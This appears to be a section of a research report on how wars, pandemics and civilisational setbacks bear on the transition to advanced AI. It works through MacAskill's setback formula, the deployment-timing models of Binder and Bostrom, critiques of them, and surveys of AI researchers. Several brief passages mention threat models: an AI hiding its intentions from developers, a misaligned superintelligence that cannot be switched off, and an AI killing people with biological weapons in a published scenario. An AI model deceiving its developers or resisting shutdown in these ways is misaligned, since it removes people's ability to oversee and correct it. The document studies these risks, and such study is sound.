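The formula also gives a way to compare preventing an existential catastrophe on the first attempt with preventing a setback afterwards. Differentiating $E$ shows that a small reduction in $p$ is worth an amount proportional to $1-q$, and an equal reduction in $q$ is worth an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. The two matter equally when

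$$p(1-p) = 1-q.$$

With $p$ at 17%, this happens only if $q$ is about 86%. The table shows how many times more effective cutting $p$ by one percentage point is than cutting $q$ by the same amount.

| | $q$ = 10% | $q$ = 50% | $q$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ = 5% | 18.9 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| $p$ = 10% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| $p$ = 25% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| $p$ = 50% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Reducing $p$ usually does more good because it helps on every attempt, while reducing $q$ only makes further attempts less likely. But once $p$ is above about 11%, reducing $q$ always does at least a tenth as much good as reducing $p$ by the same amount, so setbacks would deserve attention if they were much easier to prevent.

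One reader questioned whether percentage points were the right unit, since doubling the money spent on a problem may instead cut its risk by a certain fraction. On that basis, cutting $p$ and cutting $q$ matter equally when $q = 1/(2-p)$, or about 55% with $p$ at 17%. But at MacAskill's 10% for $q$, cutting $p$ by a tenth does about eleven times as much as cutting $q$ by a tenth. Preventing the first existential catastrophe matters much more on either measure.

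### Whether the second attempt would be as dangerous

If the risk on the second attempt is $p_2$, the extra danger becomes $(1-p)qp_2$. MacAskill expects $p_2$ to be higher than $p$ because he thinks today's society is handling AI better than most societies would, though he calls that a low bar. If AI poses a 5% existential risk now and would pose a 20% risk on the second attempt, a 10% chance of a setback adds nearly two percentage points of Sisyphus risk, about 40% of the original risk from AI.

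The best objection in the comments is that a first success at alignment may be evidence that a second attempt would succeed too. Flips of a fair coin are independent, but if a coin has either two heads or two tails, getting heads once means the next flip will also be heads. Alignment may be more like this second kind of coin. If it turns out to be easy, it should be easy again after a setback.

The truth may well be a mixture. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy, with a 2% risk of catastrophe on each attempt, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with an 82% risk. The overall risk on the first attempt is 10%. If the first attempt succeeds, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 10% to 2%, because most hard cases would have ended in catastrophe. The risk on the second attempt is then 3.6%, so Sisyphus risk is about a third of what the simple formula gives.

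MacAskill accepted the point and replied that it makes pandemics relatively more important, since the danger from them depends more on chance. The objection also assumes that later developers would be as competent as the first. If careful people had only just succeeded, their success would be weak evidence that a careless government could solve the same problem.

### Setbacks before advanced AI arrives

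MacAskill's formula applies only to catastrophes that come after humanity has got through the arrival of advanced AI, so it doesn't cover a war or pandemic next year. One reader noticed that the draft was unclear about where the first attempt ends, and MacAskill agreed that it ends once people have learned to align even superintelligence.

A setback before advanced AI postpones the danger from AI, so a different society faces it. Suppose that AI poses a 10% risk to today's society. A 10% chance of a setback beforehand raises the overall risk from AI by one percentage point if the later society would face a 20% risk, and lowers it by half a point if the later society would face a 5% risk. If both societies would face the same risk, the setback doesn't change the overall risk from AI. By contrast, the same chance of a setback after advanced AI adds 0.9 points even if the later society is just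 as competent, because humanity would have to survive the development of advanced AI a second time.

A setback before advanced AI could increase or reduce the danger from AI, so the third premise of the precondition argument, that a damaged society would handle AI worse, needs separate support. A setback would also be dangerous in other ways, because people might never recover, and while they rebuilt they would again be exposed to wars and pandemics.

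Most of the catastrophes forecasters consider likely would also do much less damage than MacAskill's definition requires. Several readers thought his threshold of a century was too high, and one suggested that even ten years could force humanity to repeat much of the dangerous period. After advanced AI has arrived, the outcome depends on whether people lose the aligned systems they had. Before then, a war that delayed AI by ten years would leave most of today's researchers alive, but they might be working for different employers, under governments that trusted each other even less.

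### What the survivors would lose

Chip production would be one of the first things to stop. The industry depends on factories in Taiwan and on a single Dutch company, ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest features of the leading chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A war over Taiwan could halt production of the best chips for years without setting the world back a century. AI companies could keep running their models and improving their methods on the chips they already had, but progress would slow, and governments would have more reason to fight over the remaining chips.

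After a worldwide collapse, the existing chips would not last long enough to help much. Capacitors dry out and solder joints crack. By the time survivors could power a data centre again, most of its machines would probably no longer start. Even if some did, running an old AI model would also require compatible drivers, operating systems and other software.

Digital records are fragile too. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away without power, so ordinary ones may start losing data within a few years. Hard drives hold data for longer, but after decades without use their moving parts may need expert repair. Most research on AI safety exists only in digital form. MacAskill therefore thinks survivors would be very unlikely to recover today's aligned systems, or even the general methods behind them, unless somebody had made durable copies.

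Some of MacAskill's readers disagreed. A few gigabytes of papers are easy to copy, so the information could outlast any one device if people kept moving it to new ones. Superintelligent AI, if humanity already had it, could also advise survivors for as long as some of the hardware lasted, and help them preserve its software. This objection is persuasive for a catastrophe that leaves at least one region with reliable electricity. But a region that could keep such systems running would hardly have lost a century of technology, so it mostly shows that the setbacks MacAskill describes would be rarer than he assumes.

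Knowledge that nobody has written down would be the hardest to recover. The few safety researchers learn from experience which training methods work and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. If there were 1,000 of them, a catastrophe that killed 99% of people at random would leave about ten, probably far apart and busy finding food. Knowledge of subsistence farming would be easier to preserve, because more than ten million subsistence farmers would survive.

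Survivors would lose much of the knowledge of how to build AI as well as how to make it safe, and one reader argued that the difference between the two losses matters most. The most important ideas behind today's AI might fit into a short book. If that book survived but safety researchers' experience did not, a later society could learn to build powerful AI before it learned to control it. A more hopeful reader pointed out that some methods for aligning AI closely resemble those for making it capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want, serves both purposes. A society that rediscovered it would also have made a start on alignment, though it would be as uncertain then as it is now whether that would be enough for superintelligence.

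Later generations would also have a strong incentive to recover whatever remained. A company that knew which inventions had made people rich the first time could skip decades of failed experiments. People would know that advanced AI was possible, and perhaps that it had gone badly, so governments might take the danger seriously much earlier. But investors would also know how much money AI could make, and might get it built sooner.

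### Values and political institutions

Nick Beckstead's *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015) argues that a catastrophe could do lasting harm even if technology recovered. It explains why the Open Philanthropy Project worked on disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people as well as those that could cause extinction. The past few centuries have brought scientific progress, democracy, the abolition of slavery and greater equality for women, and no earlier period had anything comparable. Nobody fully understands why this happened, so nobody can be confident that it would resume after a disaster much larger than any that modern societies have experienced. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling whose gardener knows little about trees and shouldn't assume that it will grow to its full height after losing 40% of its branches.

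Historians disagree about how much of this progress was inevitable. David Christian told Beckstead that industry in some form was almost bound to appear once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr thinks it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which nobody would have built computers or nuclear reactors. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe that destroyed the few places with that culture could stall science for decades or longer. An authoritarian government might then become the strongest power, and Beckstead thinks AI developed by such a government in a violent world would be more likely to have harmful goals.

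Past disasters provide mixed evidence. The Black Death killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans, yet wages rose, and peasants in western Europe became freer to move and to bargain with landowners. Beckstead argues that it came before rapid progress began and so couldn't have interrupted it. The world wars came afterwards, and science and democracy survived both. But each war killed less than 5% of humanity, and a worse side could easily have won the second.

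The weaker part of MacAskill's argument is now the claim that present conditions are favourable. He was writing before the recent decline in democracy and arms control, and before companies began to race each other to superintelligence. Today's leading AI developers still work in societies that are more open than most in history, where employees can resign in protest and journalists can report why. A society picked at random from the past would probably be worse. But the later society would differ from a random one because its people would inherit books and memories of ours, and MacAskill admits he isn't confident that its values would be worse.

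War is the more direct threat to cooperation on AI. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), argues that wars make governments spend heavily on new weapons, accept greater risks to get them first, and distrust one another. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons after wars with their neighbours. A pandemic or a financial crash could have similar effects if it led to war. Tomasik fears that rivals in a hurry would build whatever AI they could get to work, with no time to reach a compromise between their interests.

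His main concern is to reduce suffering. In 2015 he withdrew his support for efforts to prevent extinction from causes other than AI, because humanity might spread suffering into space. Few people share that conclusion, but his account of war doesn't depend on it. The account does assume that governments would control the most powerful AI. Private companies lead AI development today, though a government at war would have the motive and the legal power to direct them.

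MacAskill also concludes that if a single, widely trusted coalition controlled the most powerful AI, fewer governments would be able to start a world war, so there would be fewer setbacks. He grants that an incompetent or malevolent coalition would be terrifying. One reader added that other nuclear powers might attack to stop any coalition from gaining that much control, so the attempt could cause the setback it was meant to prevent.

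### Whether a setback could buy time

The opposite view is that society is not ready for advanced AI, so a disaster that delayed it might improve humanity's chances. Researchers would have more time to work on alignment, and survivors might be more careful with dangerous technology. A commenter on Beckstead's essay suggested that people who doubt institutions will improve quickly enough might see such a disaster as the only way to reach a good outcome.

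Beckstead thinks the extra time would be worth less than it seems. Preparing for a technology decades ahead is hard because nobody yet knows what problems it will bring. A catastrophe could also slow the improvement of institutions as much as it slowed technology. He also expects people to learn narrow lessons. The 1918 influenza made some governments more careful about pandemics, but not about nuclear weapons. MacAskill doubts that the experience of 1918 helped much even against Covid, though one of his readers replied that experience with earlier diseases was partly why vaccines arrived so quickly.

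A rough calculation shows how much more careful the survivors would have to be. Suppose that a severe setback before advanced AI carries a 5% chance that humanity never recovers, the most that MacAskill's estimate allows. Suppose also that rebuilding exposes people to one more century of dangers other than AI, at the 7.4% risk derived from Ord's figures. The chance of reaching a second attempt at AI is then $0.95 \times 0.926$, or about 88%. Someone who thinks today's society has a 70% chance of surviving AI should prefer the setback, on these grounds alone, only if the later society would have at least an 80% chance, which means the risk from AI would have to fall from 30% to 20%. For someone who puts today's risk at 10%, no improvement would be enough, because the 88% chance of reaching the second attempt is already lower than the 90% chance of surviving the first. The calculation also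 leaves out the billions of people the setback might kill.

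## Whether advanced AI would end the other dangers, and how fast to build it

War and pandemics may be a reason to build advanced AI sooner. An AI that reliably did what people wanted could help prevent such catastrophes, and each year without it is another year of exposure to them. But each year of waiting also gives researchers time to make the AI safer. Several people have modeled this tradeoff, and their answers range from launching superintelligence immediately to waiting decades, largely because they count different dangers.

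### AI as a remedy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that sufficiently advanced AI "could remove or reduce many other risks to our survival". It could show leaders the likely results of their decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, and the best time for it depends on how fast the disease is progressing and whether a better surgeon may become available. He therefore rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, since someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

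The argument is strongest for dangers that don't exist yet. By Ord's estimates, nuclear war and climate change add very little existential risk each year, so *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that they can't justify building advanced AI faster. New technologies might justify it, for example if synthetic biology one day allowed almost anyone to cause a catastrophe. Preventing one might then require universal surveillance or much better cooperation between countries, and humanity might not manage either without AI's help.

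In that case the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose a future technology carries a 5% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence carries a 10% risk. If the other technology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is $0.95 \times 0.9$, or 85.5%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the chance is 90%. Building superintelligence first would then be worth it even if hurrying raised its risk to 14%.

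All of this assumes that an aligned superintelligence would remove the other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats this as true almost by definition, because an aligned system is not itself a danger and a superintelligent one is powerful enough to deal with the rest. In practice, an AI that faithfully served one government might help it win wars as well as avoid them, and leaders can ignore its good advice.

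### Binder's model

Damon Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, sets that doubt aside and asks when to deploy a superintelligence. Let $h$ be the hazard rate for extinction from all other causes, and let $a(t)$ be the chance that a superintelligence deployed at time $t$ is aligned. Binder assumes that an aligned one would secure humanity's future and that an unaligned one would end it. The chance of a good outcome is still the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the AI, but the second chance can now improve with time:

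$$P(t) = e^{-ht}\,a(t).$$

Waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion $h$ each year and raises the second by a proportion $a'(t)/a(t)$. The best time to deploy is when the two are equal:

$$\frac{a'(t)}{a(t)} = h.$$

Now suppose that the risk from AI starts at $p_0$ and falls at a constant rate $k$ as research continues. At time $t$ the risk is $p = p_0e^{-kt}$, and the chance of alignment is $1-p$. The condition becomes $kp/(1-p) = h$, so

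$$p = \frac{h}{h+k}.$$

This is the highest risk from AI that humanity should accept, and it is better to wait while the risk is above this level. In Binder's example, AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, which makes the highest acceptable risk about 1%. If the background hazard is 1% a year, it rises to about 9%.

| Background hazard per year | AI risk falls 1% a year | AI risk falls 10% a year | AI risk falls 50% a year |
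|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |

The starting risk affects only the length of the wait. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 30 years when the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and waiting that long raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%. When the hazard is 1% a year, the best wait is about 8 years and raises the chance only to 84%.

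The hazard derived from Ord's figures, 0.077% a year, gives an acceptable AI risk of 0.8%. That is a little too strict, because Binder's hazard covers only extinction, and a catastrophe that people survived could still greatly reduce their chances of surviving the transition to AI. If such a catastrophe halved those chances, it would count for about half as much as an existential one. If the risk of such catastrophes were 0.1–0.5% a year, the acceptable AI risk would be about 1–3%. Ord's 10% for AI is well above that, so someone who accepts his figures should prefer to wait if waiting makes AI safer at roughly the assumed rate.

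Nobody has measured how much each year of research reduces the risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, that reduction is more than ten times the yearly background risk, so delay would be clearly worthwhile if the guess is right. But progress could be slower than this, because the easiest safety problems may already have been solved, or faster, because more people now work in the field and can test their ideas on more capable systems.

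If research makes no difference, $k$ is zero and the acceptable risk is 100%. Humanity should then deploy the AI however dangerous it is, because a constant background hazard would eventually destroy everyone anyway. That follows only if the hazard never falls close to zero by other means, such as disarmament and better defences against disease. If it did, humanity could wait indefinitely or do without superintelligence.

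### Why frightened governments would accept more risk

Binder also points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or their country's, than about humanity's. A nuclear war might destroy a government without coming close to ending humanity. If a government puts its yearly risk of being destroyed at 1%, it should be willing to deploy an AI with a 9% chance of killing everyone, even though the best limit on that chance for humanity as a whole might be 1%.

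This can make progress in safety research dangerous. Suppose the risk from AI is 12% and somebody publishes a method that reduces it to 5%. A government that accepts a risk of up to 9% will now deploy the AI, even though humanity would have done better to wait. Binder calls this risk compensation, by analogy with drivers who go faster because they are wearing a seat belt.

Without the new method, however, the government in this example would have deployed the AI about three years later, when ordinary progress had reduced the risk to 9%. The method therefore lowers the risk humanity faces from 9% to 5%. It does harm only if those three years would have brought something better, such as an agreement between rivals to wait. Making governments feel more secure would help more reliably, because it would lower the risk they were willing to accept.

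### The best date for people alive today

Individuals face a much higher hazard than governments do, since everyone now alive will die. Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only people who already exist. From that perspective, the main harm of delay is that people grow old and die before AI can help them. He leaves the analysis of existential risk, which would include future generations, for later work.

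His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

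$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. If AI added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread, because in this comparison waiting never makes the AI safer. Bostrom then adds safety progress. Let $m_0$ be the yearly chance that a person dies before superintelligence arrives and $m_1$ the chance afterwards. Rearranging the solution in his appendix gives the acceptable risk at launch:

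$$p = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}.$$

This is Binder's formula with individual deaths in place of extinction, plus a small correction for deaths after AI arrived. Bostrom sets $m_0$ at 2.5% and $m_1$ at 0.07%. With no safety progress, the formula gives 97% again. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, it gives 19%, compared with Binder's 1%. The two models can describe the same AI and the same rate of research, and their results differ almost entirely because Bostrom's counts ordinary deaths.

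The table gives some of the best waiting times in Bostrom's basic model.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

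Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

The results also depend on how people value very long lives. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, immediate launch is best in the basic model. If people discount each future year by 3%, the distant centuries count for much less, and the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, immediate launch is best again. If extra years also become less valuable as a life gets longer, the best wait is 4.4 years.

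Bostrom's constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He assumes 2.5% a year, but the 170,000 or so daily deaths he cites amount to roughly 0.75% of humanity a year, less than a third of that. The 2.5% corresponds to an average of forty remaining years of life, but most of those deaths are decades away. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%. The best wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to roughly ten years, allowing for the ageing of people now alive.

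### Building quickly, then pausing

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. In his examples, risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that.

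With these rates, the best pause is often between a few months and a little over a year. For example, if AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause in one scenario is 1.3 years. If people could also choose how soon to build AGI, Bostrom finds that the best choice in that scenario would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

The case for rushing the first stage depends on the burst of safety progress that is supposed to follow. If the finished system were too opaque to study or good at hiding its intentions, developers would have given up years of preparation for very little. Developers would also have to pause just when deployment was most profitable and rivals were close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that competition could make a pause short. He also warns that AI systems just short of AGI might make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading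 the ability to make biological weapons, which would make a long pause riskier.

### Replies to Bostrom

Most of the criticism of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns future generations. Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, compared the paper's moral standpoint to that of someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others he kills. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

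Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible morality, and he sees value in working out what each part implies. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. Habryka granted that people care less about future generations, but thought this very different from not minding whether humanity goes extinct.

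One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best selfish plan is to launch after eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The less selfish plan is to wait 11 years, which lowers life expectancy to 1,008 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Every launch date in Bostrom's basic table moved at least four years later. The case for hurrying therefore depends on people caring almost nothing about what happens after they die.

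The same reader found an error in one of Bostrom's published waiting times. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom lists 14 years, but his own formula gives about 31.

Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive now want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to do well, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay, while concern for elderly parents favours speed, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He conceded that accounting for the wish for the world not to end would require the analysis of existential risk he had left out.

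Some readers thought the paper compared too few outcomes. They argued that AI could help a small group enslave everyone else, which might be worse than death, or that the rich might keep the longer lives for themselves. Others thought that biotechnology or narrower AI could extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. But even when he assumed that death rates fell to their post-AI level as soon as AGI existed, the best pauses became only modestly longer, partly because he still discounted future years by 3%.

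In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse in advance. If readers object that the conclusion is reckless, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one perspective, while policymakers may remember the conclusion and forget the qualification. Häggström is particularly troubled that Bostrom's model can favour immediate launch at a 95% risk of extinction. The basic model gives that result only if waiting would never make AI any safer, but Bostrom's paper does present it.

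Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy makes the omission more obvious, because a patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas most people would have no say over launching a superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't seem to have answered Häggström directly. In reply to a similar comment from Kulveit, he said that one can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. That is true, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection, because a calculation about a risk that everyone bears doesn't by itself give a few people the right to take it.

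Häggström and Bostrom each have a point about the calculation's purpose. The paper says it does not support any particular policy, and its results are too sensitive to its assumptions to support one. But the calculation does show that delay harms people, which is easy to overlook when comparing only probabilities of extinction.

In Bostrom's model, ordinary illness and ageing are a much stronger reason to hurry than the catastrophes that threaten civilisation. War and pandemics matter less to the paper than its opening suggests. Bostrom told a reader that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic before superintelligence would be devastating for people alive now, even if humanity later recovered. But adding 0.5% a year to his assumed 2.5% death rate to represent such disasters raises the acceptable AI risk only from 19% to 22%, even if each disaster kills everyone.

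### Growth and existential risk

In the economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster technological progress may raise the danger in the short run but usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Their first reason is that a faster-growing society spends less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage carries a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe, a society that takes a century to pass through it faces a total risk of 39%, compared with 22% if it takes fifty years. A society that stopped growing at that stage would face the same yearly risk forever.

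Their second reason is that richer people have more to spend on safety and more reason to spend it. As people get richer, an extra thousand dollars matters less to them, and staying alive matters more because they have more to enjoy. The yearly risk can therefore rise as dangerous technologies appear, then fall as people spend more on protection.

The first argument applies to state risks, such as living with nuclear arsenals. With a transition risk, faster growth only brings the danger forward, and increases it if it leaves less time for testing. Deploying superintelligence looks more like a transition risk. The first argument is also about the speed of technology in general, so it doesn't show that AI should advance faster than the methods for controlling it. The second argument works only if governments spend the money on safety, and companies in a race have an incentive to spend it on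 the next system.

In the simplest model in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction each year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk of extinction then cancels out the 10% gain in consumption. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today.

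How long people should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when the total risk would be about 4%.

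Bostrom notes in his survey of earlier work that the risk worth accepting in Jones's model becomes much larger if AI also reduces death rates. This is because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income does. Jones's result is then closer to Bostrom's, for much the same reason.

Jones's simple model leaves out a reason to wait and a reason to hurry, because in it waiting doesn't make AI safer and using AI doesn't reduce the risk of war or engineered pandemics. The model also optimistically assumes that people can stop using AI at will. They might not be able to switch off a misaligned superintelligence, and hospitals and armies might depend on it by then.

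### Whether the danger would fall

Binder, Aschenbrenner and Trammell all describe versions of the time of perils hypothesis, which David Thorstad challenges in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). He starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value $v$ and the same existential risk $r$. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is $v/r$. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of survival by $fr$, so it is worth

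$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. A higher risk makes the cut larger in percentage points but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel out.

The result changes if the danger ends. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and falls to 1 in 10,000 in every later century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 167 centuries. If the later risk falls only to 1 in 100, the same cut is worth about 1.7 centuries. Thorstad argues that the risk has to fall very far and stay low, and that people who call this a time of perils rarely give strong reasons to expect both.

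Thorstad objects that an early version of the growth argument, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, treats the production of consumer goods as the source of danger. This fits climate change better than AI or engineered diseases, which come from new knowledge. The later version with Trammell partly answers this objection by tying the danger to technology itself. Thorstad also doubts that space settlement or growing wisdom would make people safe enough. His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) questions whether AI could improve itself rapidly to superintelligence, partly because good ideas become harder to find. The recent speed-up in AI research weakens this objection for the next few years, but the speed-up may not continue.

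The research organisation Rethink Priorities extended Thorstad's model in 2023. Arvo Muñoz Morán's *How bad would human extinction be?* considers other patterns of risk, including several dangerous periods separated by safer ones. That pattern may describe AI better than a single time of perils. Superintelligence might end the danger from natural pandemics and then help people invent weapons nobody has yet imagined. The organisation's *Charting the precipice* also examines how the value of reducing risk now depends on how soon the dangerous period ends and how low the risk is afterwards.

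Superintelligence could end the other dangers only if it were aligned with people who wanted to end them. It would also have to detect hidden laboratories and missiles in countries that hadn't agreed to inspections, and prevent anyone from dismantling the protection later. A single system with power over every government might do all this, but it would put everyone at the mercy of whoever controlled it. Several rival systems would be less tyrannical, but they might end up in a stand-off like the one between today's nuclear powers.

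Whether AI would end the other dangers or only reduce them matters less for when to launch it than for whether to launch it at all. If the goal is to maximise humanity's expected survival time, and AI would reduce the hazard from $h$ to $h_1$ instead of to zero, the acceptable risk is $(h-h_1)/(h+k)$, where $k$ is the rate at which AI risk falls. This is the same formula as Bostrom's. If $h$ is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the acceptable launch risk is about 0.5% for an AI that halves the hazard and 1% for one that removes it. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the acceptable risk is $1-h_1/h$, which is 50% for an AI that halves the hazard and 99% for one that cuts it a hundredfold. If AI would increase the hazard, it is better never to launch it, however well aligned it is.

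### What each answer depends on

| Source | What waiting costs | Result | What changes it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Extinction from other causes | Accept about 1% AI risk, with a 0.1% yearly hazard and 10% yearly safety progress | The rate of safety progress compared with the hazard |
| Bostrom | Mostly ordinary deaths | Accept about 19% AI risk with the same safety progress | How much people care about future generations |
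| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | More years at a dangerous level of technology | Faster growth usually lowers total risk | Whether danger comes from time spent or from each new step |
| Jones | Slower growth | Use AI for about 4.5 to 40 years in these examples | How quickly extra income loses its value |

Binder's question is the closest to this report's, which is whether humanity can survive the transition. In his model, making the world safer from other catastrophes lets humanity wait until AI is much safer, as well as protecting people in the meantime. Bostrom similarly writes that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

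## Why AI researchers may neglect the question

If a war or a pandemic could decide how the transition to advanced AI turns out, one might expect people who study AI to write about such events often. No one seems to have directly measured how much they think about them, but surveys, published scenarios, research agendas and funding provide indirect evidence.

### What surveys ask

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) is the largest published survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading venues. It asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, on the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Another question covered eleven worrying scenarios, all involving AI. Engineered viruses appeared only as something a dangerous group might make with AI's help.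 Respondents also judged how valuable it was to work on alignment, but only compared with other problems in AI.

Almost all of these questions also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Repeating questions lets researchers track how opinions change, but it also means that a subject left out in 2016 tends to stay out. AI Impacts published a fourth round in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier, as reported in the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

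Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts, most of them academics, to rate nine statements about AI. None of the statements mentioned a danger from outside AI. Field had based them on objections that AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews, and if many interviewees had said that nuclear war worried them more, he might well have included that. However, the interviewer had just presented them with arguments about AI risk, so they had little reason to bring up anything else. The survey did include some material on outside dangers, since some participants read an extract from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which concentrates on other technologies.

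Two surveys from 2026 are similar. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected the judgements of 272 experts over several rounds. They considered 24 categories of risk from AI and thought 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In October the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and the questions described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* all concern AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is a partial exception. In it, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. But that question doesn't cover how politics might affect AI, which the precondition argument also depends on.

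All of this is better evidence about the people who write surveys than about the researchers who answer them. If a survey asked heart surgeons only about surgery, their answers wouldn't show that they ignored cancer.

### Scenarios, research agendas and money

Published scenarios are more revealing, because their writers can include whatever they think matters. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model, both governments consider military action, and in one ending an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. All of these dangers come from AI or the race to build it, and the scenario includes no natural pandemic that interrupts the research or war that starts over something else.

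Research agendas have a similar gap. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, set out five problems in the behaviour of AI systems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework covers biological weapons only as something its models might help people make. By contrast, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed using machine learning to help leaders make better decisions in crises.

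Some researchers do connect AI with other catastrophes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that even existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse, though its authors call it only a first step. Like most such work, it examines how AI affects other dangers. The best-known writing on how those dangers affect AI, by Beckstead, Tomasik and MacAskill, comes from people who study global priorities, not from AI laboratories.

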